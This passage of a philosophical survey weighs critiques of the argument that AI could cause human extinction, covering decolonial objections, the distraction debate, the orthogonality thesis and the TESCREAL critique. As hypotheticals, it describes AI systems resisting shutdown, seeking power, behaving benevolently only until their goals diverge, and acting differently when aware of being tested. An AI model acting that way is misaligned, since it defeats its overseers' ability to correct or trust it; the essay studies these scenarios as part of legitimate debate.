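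Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury made a related complaint in 2020. According to the political theorist Joe Davidson in *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), they argued that visions of the end of the world in the climate debate often present the fears of prosperous people in the Global North as everyone's, and marginalize environmentalists from the South. Davidson connects complaints of this kind with the view that for many oppressed groups the world has already ended. He cites the Indigenous theorist Nick Estes, who calls Indigenous people "post-apocalyptic", and the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who describes Black history as one apocalypse after another.

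Davidson defends apocalyptic talk when it comes "from below", because people whom the present order excludes can use the idea of its end to explain their situation and imagine a different one. But he rejects it when it comes "from above", because powerful people already have many options and talk of doom hides them. One of his examples is Silicon Valley billionaires who name misaligned AI among the threats they hope to escape in bunkers or space colonies. This criticism fits a company leader who presents a race to superintelligence as inevitable better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that governments can and should stop the race. In both cases, it addresses the warning's political effects, not whether the warning is correct.

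Davidson also argues that every apocalyptic vision, including the fear that nuclear war would extinguish humanity, refers to the end of a particular world. This is hard to accept, because extinction would end every world, including those that conquered peoples have managed to rebuild. Past catastrophes are still a good reason to ask who is speaking when someone mentions "the world".

Singh and Vale could still be right that present harms deserve greater concern. One could compare these harms with the risk from AI by expected deaths. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million. This comparison requires an estimate of the chance of takeover, which Singh and Vale never give. They could argue instead that people who profit from a harm owe it to the victims to stop it, whatever the chance of a larger disaster. They would then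 not need to show that the two dangers are equally large.

### Kasirzadeh on catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh connects present harms to existential risk without changing whose survival is at stake. According to what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. According to her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

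Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments and companies watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do. Countries that might have helped one another are busy with their own crises, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

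Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require AI that seeks power, so it could happen even if orthogonality and instrumental convergence were false. Singh and Vale anticipated part of the idea when they wrote of social harms that together become existential. But her scenario ends with the possible collapse of civilisation everywhere, whereas their cases concern particular populations in the South. Her hypothesis also differs from "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems without a collapse.

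The weak point of the argument is its last step. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This shows how quickly a shock can travel, but not that recovery would be impossible, and the world economy did recover. Her scenario makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine than a permanent one. She allows for this by also offering a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk.

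The accumulative hypothesis supplements the catastrophe argument without refuting it, since both kinds of danger could be real. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends that central bodies oversee the development of the most advanced AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material, while a network of other bodies tracks how harms combine across sectors. A critic who wants action on surveillance and a safety writer who fears takeover could both support this plan, though they might disagree about how to divide the funding.

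### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Singh and Vale conclude that distant AI apocalypses "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards" in the South. They suggest that some dangers attract more interest because they are sudden, easy to picture and flattering to human ingenuity. Many critics with no interest in decolonial theory also call extinction talk a distraction.

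Even if Singh and Vale are right that a focus on AI takeover draws attention away from other problems, this doesn't affect the five premises about AI. It does bear on premise 6, because giving takeover high priority does harm if other problems are neglected as a result. How much of that harm is acceptable depends on how likely takeover is, and a critic has to examine the other premises to judge that.

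Critics sometimes presuppose, in their choice of words, that existential risk from AI is not real. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" implies that AI takeover is not a genuine danger, which is the point in dispute. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) says the core issue is whether the danger is real. He cites the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who calls AI existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, he says, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, but if she is wrong, it would be a mistake to silence safety researchers.

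Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, found that calls for the other side to withdraw came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and loss of privacy. He had expected the two fields to accuse each other equally. He also complains that critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk. He explains their attitude partly by psychology, suggesting that people used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that kills everyone, though he admits that this is speculation. Like the critics' explanations of why safety writers are afraid, it does not show who is right.

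Swoboda and colleagues give the distraction argument a more careful hearing. They reconstruct it from journalism, blog posts and interviews as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
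- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract people from those harms.

Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to 25.2 billion dollars, but Singh and Vale think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in many industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers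 to publish safety frameworks. The new law makes the veto poor evidence of where legislators' attention lies, though it does not show that they have neglected present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that "some" distraction may happen in practice. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may matter a great deal for present harms but very little for preventing takeover. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully, and some of that evidence comes from a single blog post by Erich Grunewald.

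They also found that critics of existential-risk claims mostly made their case in the media, and that hardly any scholarly work had developed that case rigorously and in full. This was broadly fair in January 2025, although they overlooked at least one exception. They discuss a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad but not his scholarly paper against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. In that paper, Thorstad directly challenges the usual case for premise 1, arguing that research becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out and that hardware meets physical limits.

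*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes another direct challenge, arguing that sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. This evidence has weakened because AI systems now help with coding and research at the companies that build them, although that is not yet an intelligence explosion.

### What the survey experiments measured

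Researchers can test whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

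One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

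The table shows how existential headlines changed the average ratings. A star marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
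| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). The fall did not appear in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

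Reading five headlines once is also a much weaker exposure than months of news coverage. When Hoes and Gilardi asked about existential harm on a ten-point scale in Study 3, even the expected rise was not statistically significant after correction. If the headlines barely changed what people thought about extinction, they were unlikely to draw attention away from other worries.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a fair summary of the study. The safety-side post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

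Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Public opinion may therefore be the wrong place to look for a distraction effect.

### Limited budgets and policy agendas

Singh and Vale were mainly concerned with research agendas. They wrote that institutions in the North decide which problems receive limited research money. A foundation could move its grants from electronic waste to AI takeover without any change in public opinion, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would not detect the move. Hoes and Gilardi also did not survey anyone in the Global South.

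Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the best recent version of this reply. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other problems. As evidence that talk of extinction affects policy, they note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning before the European Parliament in 2023. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in debates about existential risk, to chair a working group on its AI code of practice. They also cite SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft.

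These examples show influence, but not that any other problem was neglected as a result. In one of them, Bareis and colleagues say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Häggström lists him among the "accelerationists", who think excessive caution is the greater danger. If Andreessen's influence has drawn attention away from present harms, talk of extinction is probably not the reason.

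Alarm about takeover may also increase total attention to AI instead of only redirecting it. Häggström notes that it could make people more interested in AI's effects generally, which might bring more money to AI ethics. He cites Grunewald's finding that attention and resources for AI ethics increased after the warnings of spring 2023, and an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. He does not regard either study as conclusive. ChatGPT was spreading at the time of the warnings and could have increased interest in both fields.

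A better test would compare grants, research posts and parliamentary time before and after extinction became a common topic, and record which harms they addressed and where. Growth in AI ethics as a whole would not answer Singh and Vale if all the new work was on bias and privacy in rich countries.

Bareis and colleagues raise another objection that does not depend on distraction. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment, energy and political conditions on which advanced AI depends. These conditions bear directly on premises 1 and 5, since a shortage of chips could delay superintelligence and control of the supply could help people stop it. However, their sample leaves out most of the debate, because they searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and much safety writing appears elsewhere. Häggström,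 for instance, relies on a long forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published outside those journals and based largely on trends in computing.

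## Mhlambi and Cave: what counts as intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis

Ali, Singh and Vale do not address premise 2, the orthogonality thesis. A critic of colonialism has an obvious way to challenge it, because the thesis is about intelligence, and Europeans long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling other people. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, has traced that history. Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard when he wrote on the subject, criticises the Western habit of treating rationality as what makes someone a person. Cave does not discuss Bostrom, and Mhlambi is mainly concerned with automated decision-making, but their work suggests an objection to the thesis.

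### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom claims only that it is logically possible to combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a subgoal is a means to something else. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that some level of intelligence rules out a large range of final goals. Pointing out that a sand-counting machine would be a strange thing to build doesn't show this.

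Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers consider certain desires irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says such a man could still be excellent at planning, which is all his definition of intelligence requires.

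Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A critic could call this separation of reason from desire a local product of eighteenth-century European philosophy. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs motivate by themselves, a very intelligent machine might never acquire them, or might have desires strong enough to override them.

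### Cave on the history of intelligence

Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the word "intelligence" evaluates people as well as describing them. Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature and are better off under a master. According to Cave, Europeans used this argument again from the seventeenth century onward to justify conquest and enslavement.

Francis Galton, the English scientist who invented the word "eugenics", tried to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement then took a French test, designed to find children who needed special education, and used it to rank everyone. During the First World War, they tested 1.75 million people for the US Army. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank "Nordic" people highest and Black Americans lowest.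 He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave thinks this history makes the fear of superintelligence easier to understand. People whose culture has long taught that the cleverer are natural masters will expect cleverer machines to enslave them. Affluent white men may worry most because claims of superior intelligence have justified their privileges, while people who already live under self-declared superiors may worry less. Like Ali's theory, this explains why people hold a belief without testing whether it is true. Cave takes no position on the science of intelligence and does not want to abandon the word. In *AI vs IQ*, a book review, he writes that he "used to be a sceptic" about the idea of a technological singularity, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around it. He evidently no longer thinks the awe is reason enough to dismiss the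 idea.

The history Cave describes weakens Bostrom's argument less than one might expect. The ideology in that history held that cleverer people were better and fit to rule, whereas the orthogonality thesis denies that ability brings goodness. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would be benevolent, humble or uninterested in accumulating possessions. Anyone who thinks that Europe's superior weapons and ships never made it morally superior already accepts something like the thesis for human beings.

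### Mhlambi on persons and relationships

Mhlambi's alternative to rationality is Ubuntu, a Sub-Saharan African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) argues that the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, violate this relational personhood. Mhlambi writes in the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that AI "has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality". He connects that view with colonialism, racism and sexism, since Europeans who defined personhood by reason also denied full personhood to most of humanity.

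Connor Wright's *Research summary* (2020) describes personhood as a state that people maintain by how they treat their community, so they can lose it and regain it. Someone who damages social progress, social harmony or human dignity becomes "Akumu-Ntu lowo" (not a person), though they are still biologically human. Wright suggests that a machine could also lose any claim to personhood, for instance by spying on people or reducing them to data points.

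Mhlambi's account redefines personhood but does not settle what a machine can do. A surveillance system that fails every test of personhood may still predict people's behaviour accurately, which is part of the danger. Bostrom does not claim that intelligence gives an agent personhood or moral worth, so he could accept Mhlambi's account of both.

Mhlambi even seems to accept part of what the orthogonality thesis requires. In the abstract of a University of Toronto talk, *The Moral Limitations of Rationality*, he argues that rationality without the context that comes from knowing other people has discriminatory effects. His argument assumes that reasoning can exist without concern for others. If present machines already reason this way, a critic needs a special reason to think that more capable ones could not.

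Some later work in this tradition focuses on which values should govern AI. Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli propose in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) that AI ethics should treat autonomy as something people have through their relationships. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (2026), Tiribelli argues that mainstream principles overlook harms to Indigenous peoples and identities because they rest on Western ideas of the person. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes how scholars use Ubuntu to challenge the idea that individuals can protect their data by giving or refusing consent, since data about one person also affects others. These proposals could be right whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true.

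### The relational objection

Cave and Mhlambi could still support a direct attack on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for one ability, the efficient pursuit of an end that is already fixed. Another tradition might call someone intelligent only if they understood other people and knew which ends were worth pursuing. The word has no direct translation even in German or ancient Greek, as Cave points out in *Intelligence*.

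The objection also has a factual side, since nobody learns to think alone. Children learn to talk, plan and foresee consequences by living with people who want things from them, and they form attachments in the process. If ability and values grow together, it may be a mistake to treat them as independent axes.

The argument about the word "intelligence" achieves little by itself, because a community that called a machine cunning instead of intelligent would be in just as much danger from it. The claim about how minds develop is more serious, because it could also be true of language models, which learn from human writing.

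But values learned in relationships don't always extend to outsiders. The English merchants who demanded free trade in human beings after 1688 had grown up in families and congregations, yet they still treated enslaved Africans as expendable. The history that decolonial critics tell is full of such people. It shows that great ability and a normal upbringing are compatible with terrible aims, though not that a mind could have any goal at all, since slave traders still wanted recognisably human things such as wealth and status.

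Bostrom accepts that members of an intelligent social species might develop loyalty to their group, resentment of free-riders and concern for their reputation, but he denies that an artificial mind must. He even describes a case in which relationships would give an agent a reason to change its final goals. If potential partners could inspect an agent's goals and would deal with it only if they trusted it, the agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, so that they could see it would keep them even when it could gain by breaking them. This is perhaps the closest Bostrom comes to Mhlambi, but the agent has this reason only while it needs partners, so a superintelligence without serious rivals would no longer have it.

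The relational objection is therefore stronger against premise 4, about whether training gives AI systems the intended goals, than against premise 2. If training on human language tends to pass on human concerns, unintended goals may be less alien than Bostrom's examples suggest, though they could still be dangerous, since human concerns include conquest.

### Removing the word "intelligence"

If the catastrophe argument depended on a culturally loaded idea of intelligence, it should fail when we replace the word "intelligence" with a plain substitute such as "ability to bring about chosen outcomes". "Superintelligence" then means a system with far more of this ability than any human.

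| Premise | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build AI that is far better than any human at bringing about chosen outcomes. | Harder to establish |
| 2 | Almost any degree of this ability can go with almost any final goal. | Survives as a claim about possibility |
| 3 | Very different final goals give an agent similar reasons to seek resources, survival and power. | Unchanged |
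| 4 | Present training methods do not reliably give AI systems the intended goals. | Unchanged |
| 5 | A system with this ability and unintended goals could overpower humanity. | Easier to establish, if premise 1 is true |
| 6 | Preventing this deserves high priority. | Unchanged |

If anything, Premise 2 becomes more plausible. A system that can deliver ten thousand parcels to the right addresses on time could do the same with food aid or rifles, because the skill doesn't determine the cargo.

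The substitution affects premises 1 and 5 more. A machine that outperforms every mathematician is superintelligent in one familiar sense, but it meets the new premise 1 only if it can also obtain materials, win people's cooperation and succeed despite resistance to its plans. Kraus's objection to premise 5, that intelligence is not the same as power, now applies to premise 1. The whole argument is no weaker, but a reader can no longer mistake evidence of cleverness for evidence of power. A machine could also be better than any one human at getting results without being better than all of humanity working together.

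Cave quotes an article in which Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and two colleagues wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He replies that intelligence tests do not measure many things people value, such as leadership, charisma, creativity and altruism. Someone who credits intelligence with everything humans have achieved will easily assume that a more intelligent machine could achieve any goal. A decolonial critic would do better to challenge that assumption than the orthogonality thesis.

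The word "chosen" in the new wording is still difficult. A Go program does not choose to play Go. If choosing an outcome includes asking whether it is worth wanting, it is no longer obvious that any level of the ability can be combined with any goal.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, turn this difficulty into an objection to the whole argument. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second, the orthogonality thesis,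 holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that someone has already set. That shift in meaning would make the argument invalid. They distinguish this objection from Cave's, which is that the word "intelligence" carries values.

Game-playing programs show why instrumental skill might not be enough for takeover. A chess program can beat every human player while knowing nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that it would win more often with more computing power, or with its opponents dead. To realise this, it has to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do so would not also question whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

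Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. For the catastrophe argument to work, this system must work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to allow the first kind of reasoning but rule out the second.

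Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger than the relational objection because it doesn't depend on any particular culture's idea of intelligence. It starts from the broad understanding of the world that safety writers themselves expect a superintelligence to have. If they are right, premise 2 fails for the kind of system that premise 5 describes.

### Whether a machine that questions its goals would change them

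Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which concluded that the standard argument is "very much alive and kicking".

A defender of the thesis can grant that AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. A system that understood people well would know that stabbing hurts them and that they care about this more than about Go. But it would still need some standard for deciding whether to give up Go. If winning is its only final goal, it will judge a change of goal by how many games it would then win. It would win fewer, so however long it reflected, it would find no reason by that standard to change. Bostrom treats this as a case of instrumental convergence, because an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to keep it.

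One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this reply. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general is more flexible than the soldier, but she is giving up a subgoal for the sake of a final goal, which Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to do routinely. She could question the war itself only if she cared about something besides winning it.

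People sometimes revise even their deepest goals, as Müller and Cannon point out. Bostrom agrees and gives the example of someone who doesn't yet care much about children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it. People have many goals, some of which conflict, and often want to become better people, so they can use one goal to criticise another. A machine with a similar mixture of goals might do the same. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that a highly intelligent machine without such a mixture be possible, and the fact that humans revise their goals does not show that every general intelligence must.

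Müller and Cannon consider two ways to save the argument and see problems with both. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would mean a machine could not discover a better goal by reflecting. They complain that safety writers neither state nor defend this assumption. However, the reply above does not depend on relativism. Counting paperclips could be an objectively worse goal than preventing suffering, and a machine might know this without caring.

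The second defence of the orthogonality thesis that Mhlambi and Cave consider is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt that this is coherent, citing Kant's view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it. This is a real disagreement, because the orthogonality thesis is false if anyone who fully understood morality would act morally and no machine could be superintelligent without that understanding. Bostrom rejects the second condition because planning well may not require the faculty that grasps moral truths, while the first condition remains unsettled.

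Müller and Cannon add that someone whose argument relies on a machine lacking moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This looks like a mistake, because the thesis is that great intelligence can be combined with an amoral final goal, and a machine that understands morality but cares only about Go has both.

They say that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that the risk is worth investigating. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. So even if they are right, a catastrophe remains possible, though it would not come from a general superintelligence.

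Their point about reflection may also matter to how likely a catastrophe is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accuses safety writers of defending orthogonality as a bare possibility and then using it as though it made hostile AI likely. Bostrom's own paper gives some grounds for this complaint, since he concludes that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is a prediction about engineering, which a thesis about logical possibility does not support. The prediction looks doubtful for systems that learn from human writing. Developers can now easily make a model that talks sensibly about fairness, though such a model may not care about it.

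### AI that need not maximise a goal

Relational critics are most convincing when they say that developers need not build AI to maximise a goal. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the field's "standard model", in which engineers build optimising machines and feed objectives into them. This is a tradition rooted in decision theory, and engineers could work differently. In Wright's account of Mhlambi's proposal, people would judge an AI system by how it fulfils its duties to a community, including marginalised people and the natural environment. The computer scientist Kush Varshney makes another proposal about how to build AI, which is to align models with particular moral traditions instead of a single universal morality.

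The claim that nobody could build a highly capable goal-maximiser is much stronger. To defend it, a critic would have to show that every possible design with enough ability also acquires a concern for others that governs its actions. Müller and Cannon come closest, but they show at most that a general intelligence could question its goals.

The catastrophe argument requires only that such a machine is possible and that there is reason to think somebody will build one, by choice or by accident. If a relational design worked reliably, premise 4 would be false for the systems that used it but could remain true for the rest. Whether other developers would adopt the design depends partly on money and law. Mhlambi's abstract traces the AI industry's faults to economic structures that colonialism helped to create, which gives him reason to be pessimistic about adoption. Companies shaped by those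 structures are unlikely to give up a profitable design just because a better one exists.

Developers would also have to check that the design had worked. Bostrom warns that a machine may promote human welfare only while doing so serves some other goal, and turn against people as soon as that changes. Until then, it could behave just like a machine that cared about the people around it.

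## Gebru and Torres: from the origins of AI safety to its forecast of extinction

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody could test such a machine properly, although they are better known for tracing the wish to build it back to eugenics. Gebru works on algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres spent years among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics, and then became one of their harshest critics. Between 2023 and 2025, Torres also came to accept much of the argument that AI could kill everyone.

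### Seven movements with a common ancestry

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping movements inspired the race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. At a 2023 public event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they coined the acronym because their draft had become unmanageable when it listed every movement each person belonged to, which in Bostrom's case was several.

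| Movement | Central idea | Associated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and life can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon change the world too fast for people to follow | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel |
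| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason with fewer biases | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | Hilary Greaves |

The argument from eugenics begins with Francis Galton, who wanted people he considered fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres said at the event that early transhumanists took eugenics a step further, wanting to create something superior to humans rather than stop at breeding the best possible humans. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of doing this without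 waiting for many generations.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they consider racist and other discriminatory attitudes "pervasive" in these movements. Members of an Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996, and a former effective altruist described an internal scoring system that would have taken points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. Wealthy supporters gave the movements influence over AI. Peter Thiel gave more than 1.6 million dollars to the organisation that became MIRI. The cryptocurrency company FTX and its sister firm provided 500 million of the 704 million dollars that the AI company Anthropic raised in its first year.

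This is good evidence about particular people and donors, and a reason to ask how the movements rank human beings. It is weaker evidence about the movements' members in general, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share these worldviews.

The history does even less to explain why anyone expects catastrophe. Torres divides the bundle's followers into "accelerationists", who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it is likely. The two groups hope for much the same future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres says that the fear arose when AGI began to look closer and some people who had hoped for it started to worry that it would destroy their utopia. The groups' shared history could help to explain why both believe people will build superhuman AI, but it cannot explain why only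 one became afraid. Dismissing the fear because of that history would be a genetic fallacy, and would discredit the accelerationists' optimism just as much.

### Testing a machine without a defined task

The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on the history involving Galton. According to the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can appropriately test an undefined system such as AGI for safety.

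A safety test needs a description of what the system should do and where it will do it. Engineers who test a lift know how much weight it has to carry and how far. A system that people may use for any task in any circumstances has no such description, so its builders can't say which tests would be enough. They also disagree about what they are building. Globaia contrasts OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which concerns economically valuable work, with one by Goertzel and a colleague that requires the machine to have thoughts and worries of its own.

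One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on many subjects. Generality also makes training data harder to check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

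Gebru and Torres direct this argument against companies that promise "safe AGI", but it also supports premise 4. Without adequate tests, nobody can know that training has given a system the intended goals. Some safety researchers take a similar position. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that people cannot safely test. The post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who worries about existential risk but complains of "the wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields". The post adds that hardly anyone working on AGI alignment thinks the answer is to write a specification.

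The claim that testing is impossible still goes too far. A hospital cannot test a new doctor on every illness, so it relies on examinations, supervision and experience with other doctors. Testers can also look for particular forbidden acts, such as a model breaking out of the computer that confines it, without defining everything the system is for. A breakout would be an important finding, but the absence of one would show much less, especially if the model may have realised that it was being tested.

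Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a clear purpose and limited scope. They also argue that the language of safety helps companies avoid accountability, a point that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* repeats. A company could also use a correct warning to avoid accountability.

### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an Asterisk essay, Ozy Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven sets of beliefs as though they held them all. Brennan accepts that the label has some use, because many debates in Silicon Valley rest on assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology. American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and the right to criticise leaders, and a medieval peasant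 would notice those shared beliefs before their disagreements. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths.

Brennan also denies that fear of AI depends on unusual ethics. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and very few of them have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Longtermists aren't alone in caring about future people, since most victims of climate change have not yet been born. Brennan thinks the disagreement is factual and writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." People who think AI might cause extinction in 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about the climate.

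This is right about whether AI is dangerous but not about what people should risk to prevent the danger. In the bioethics paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Torres mostly favours an "equivalence view", in which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that the process involves. On a "further-loss view", the absence of later generations is also a great loss.

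The difference affects how one should judge Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to stop AI. In an earlier article, Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so about five billion would die. For someone who counts only deaths, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad as that war, so they should accept at most 1.6 extra percentage points of war risk to remove one percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who also counts trillions of future people could accept far more. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about Yudkowsky's policy.

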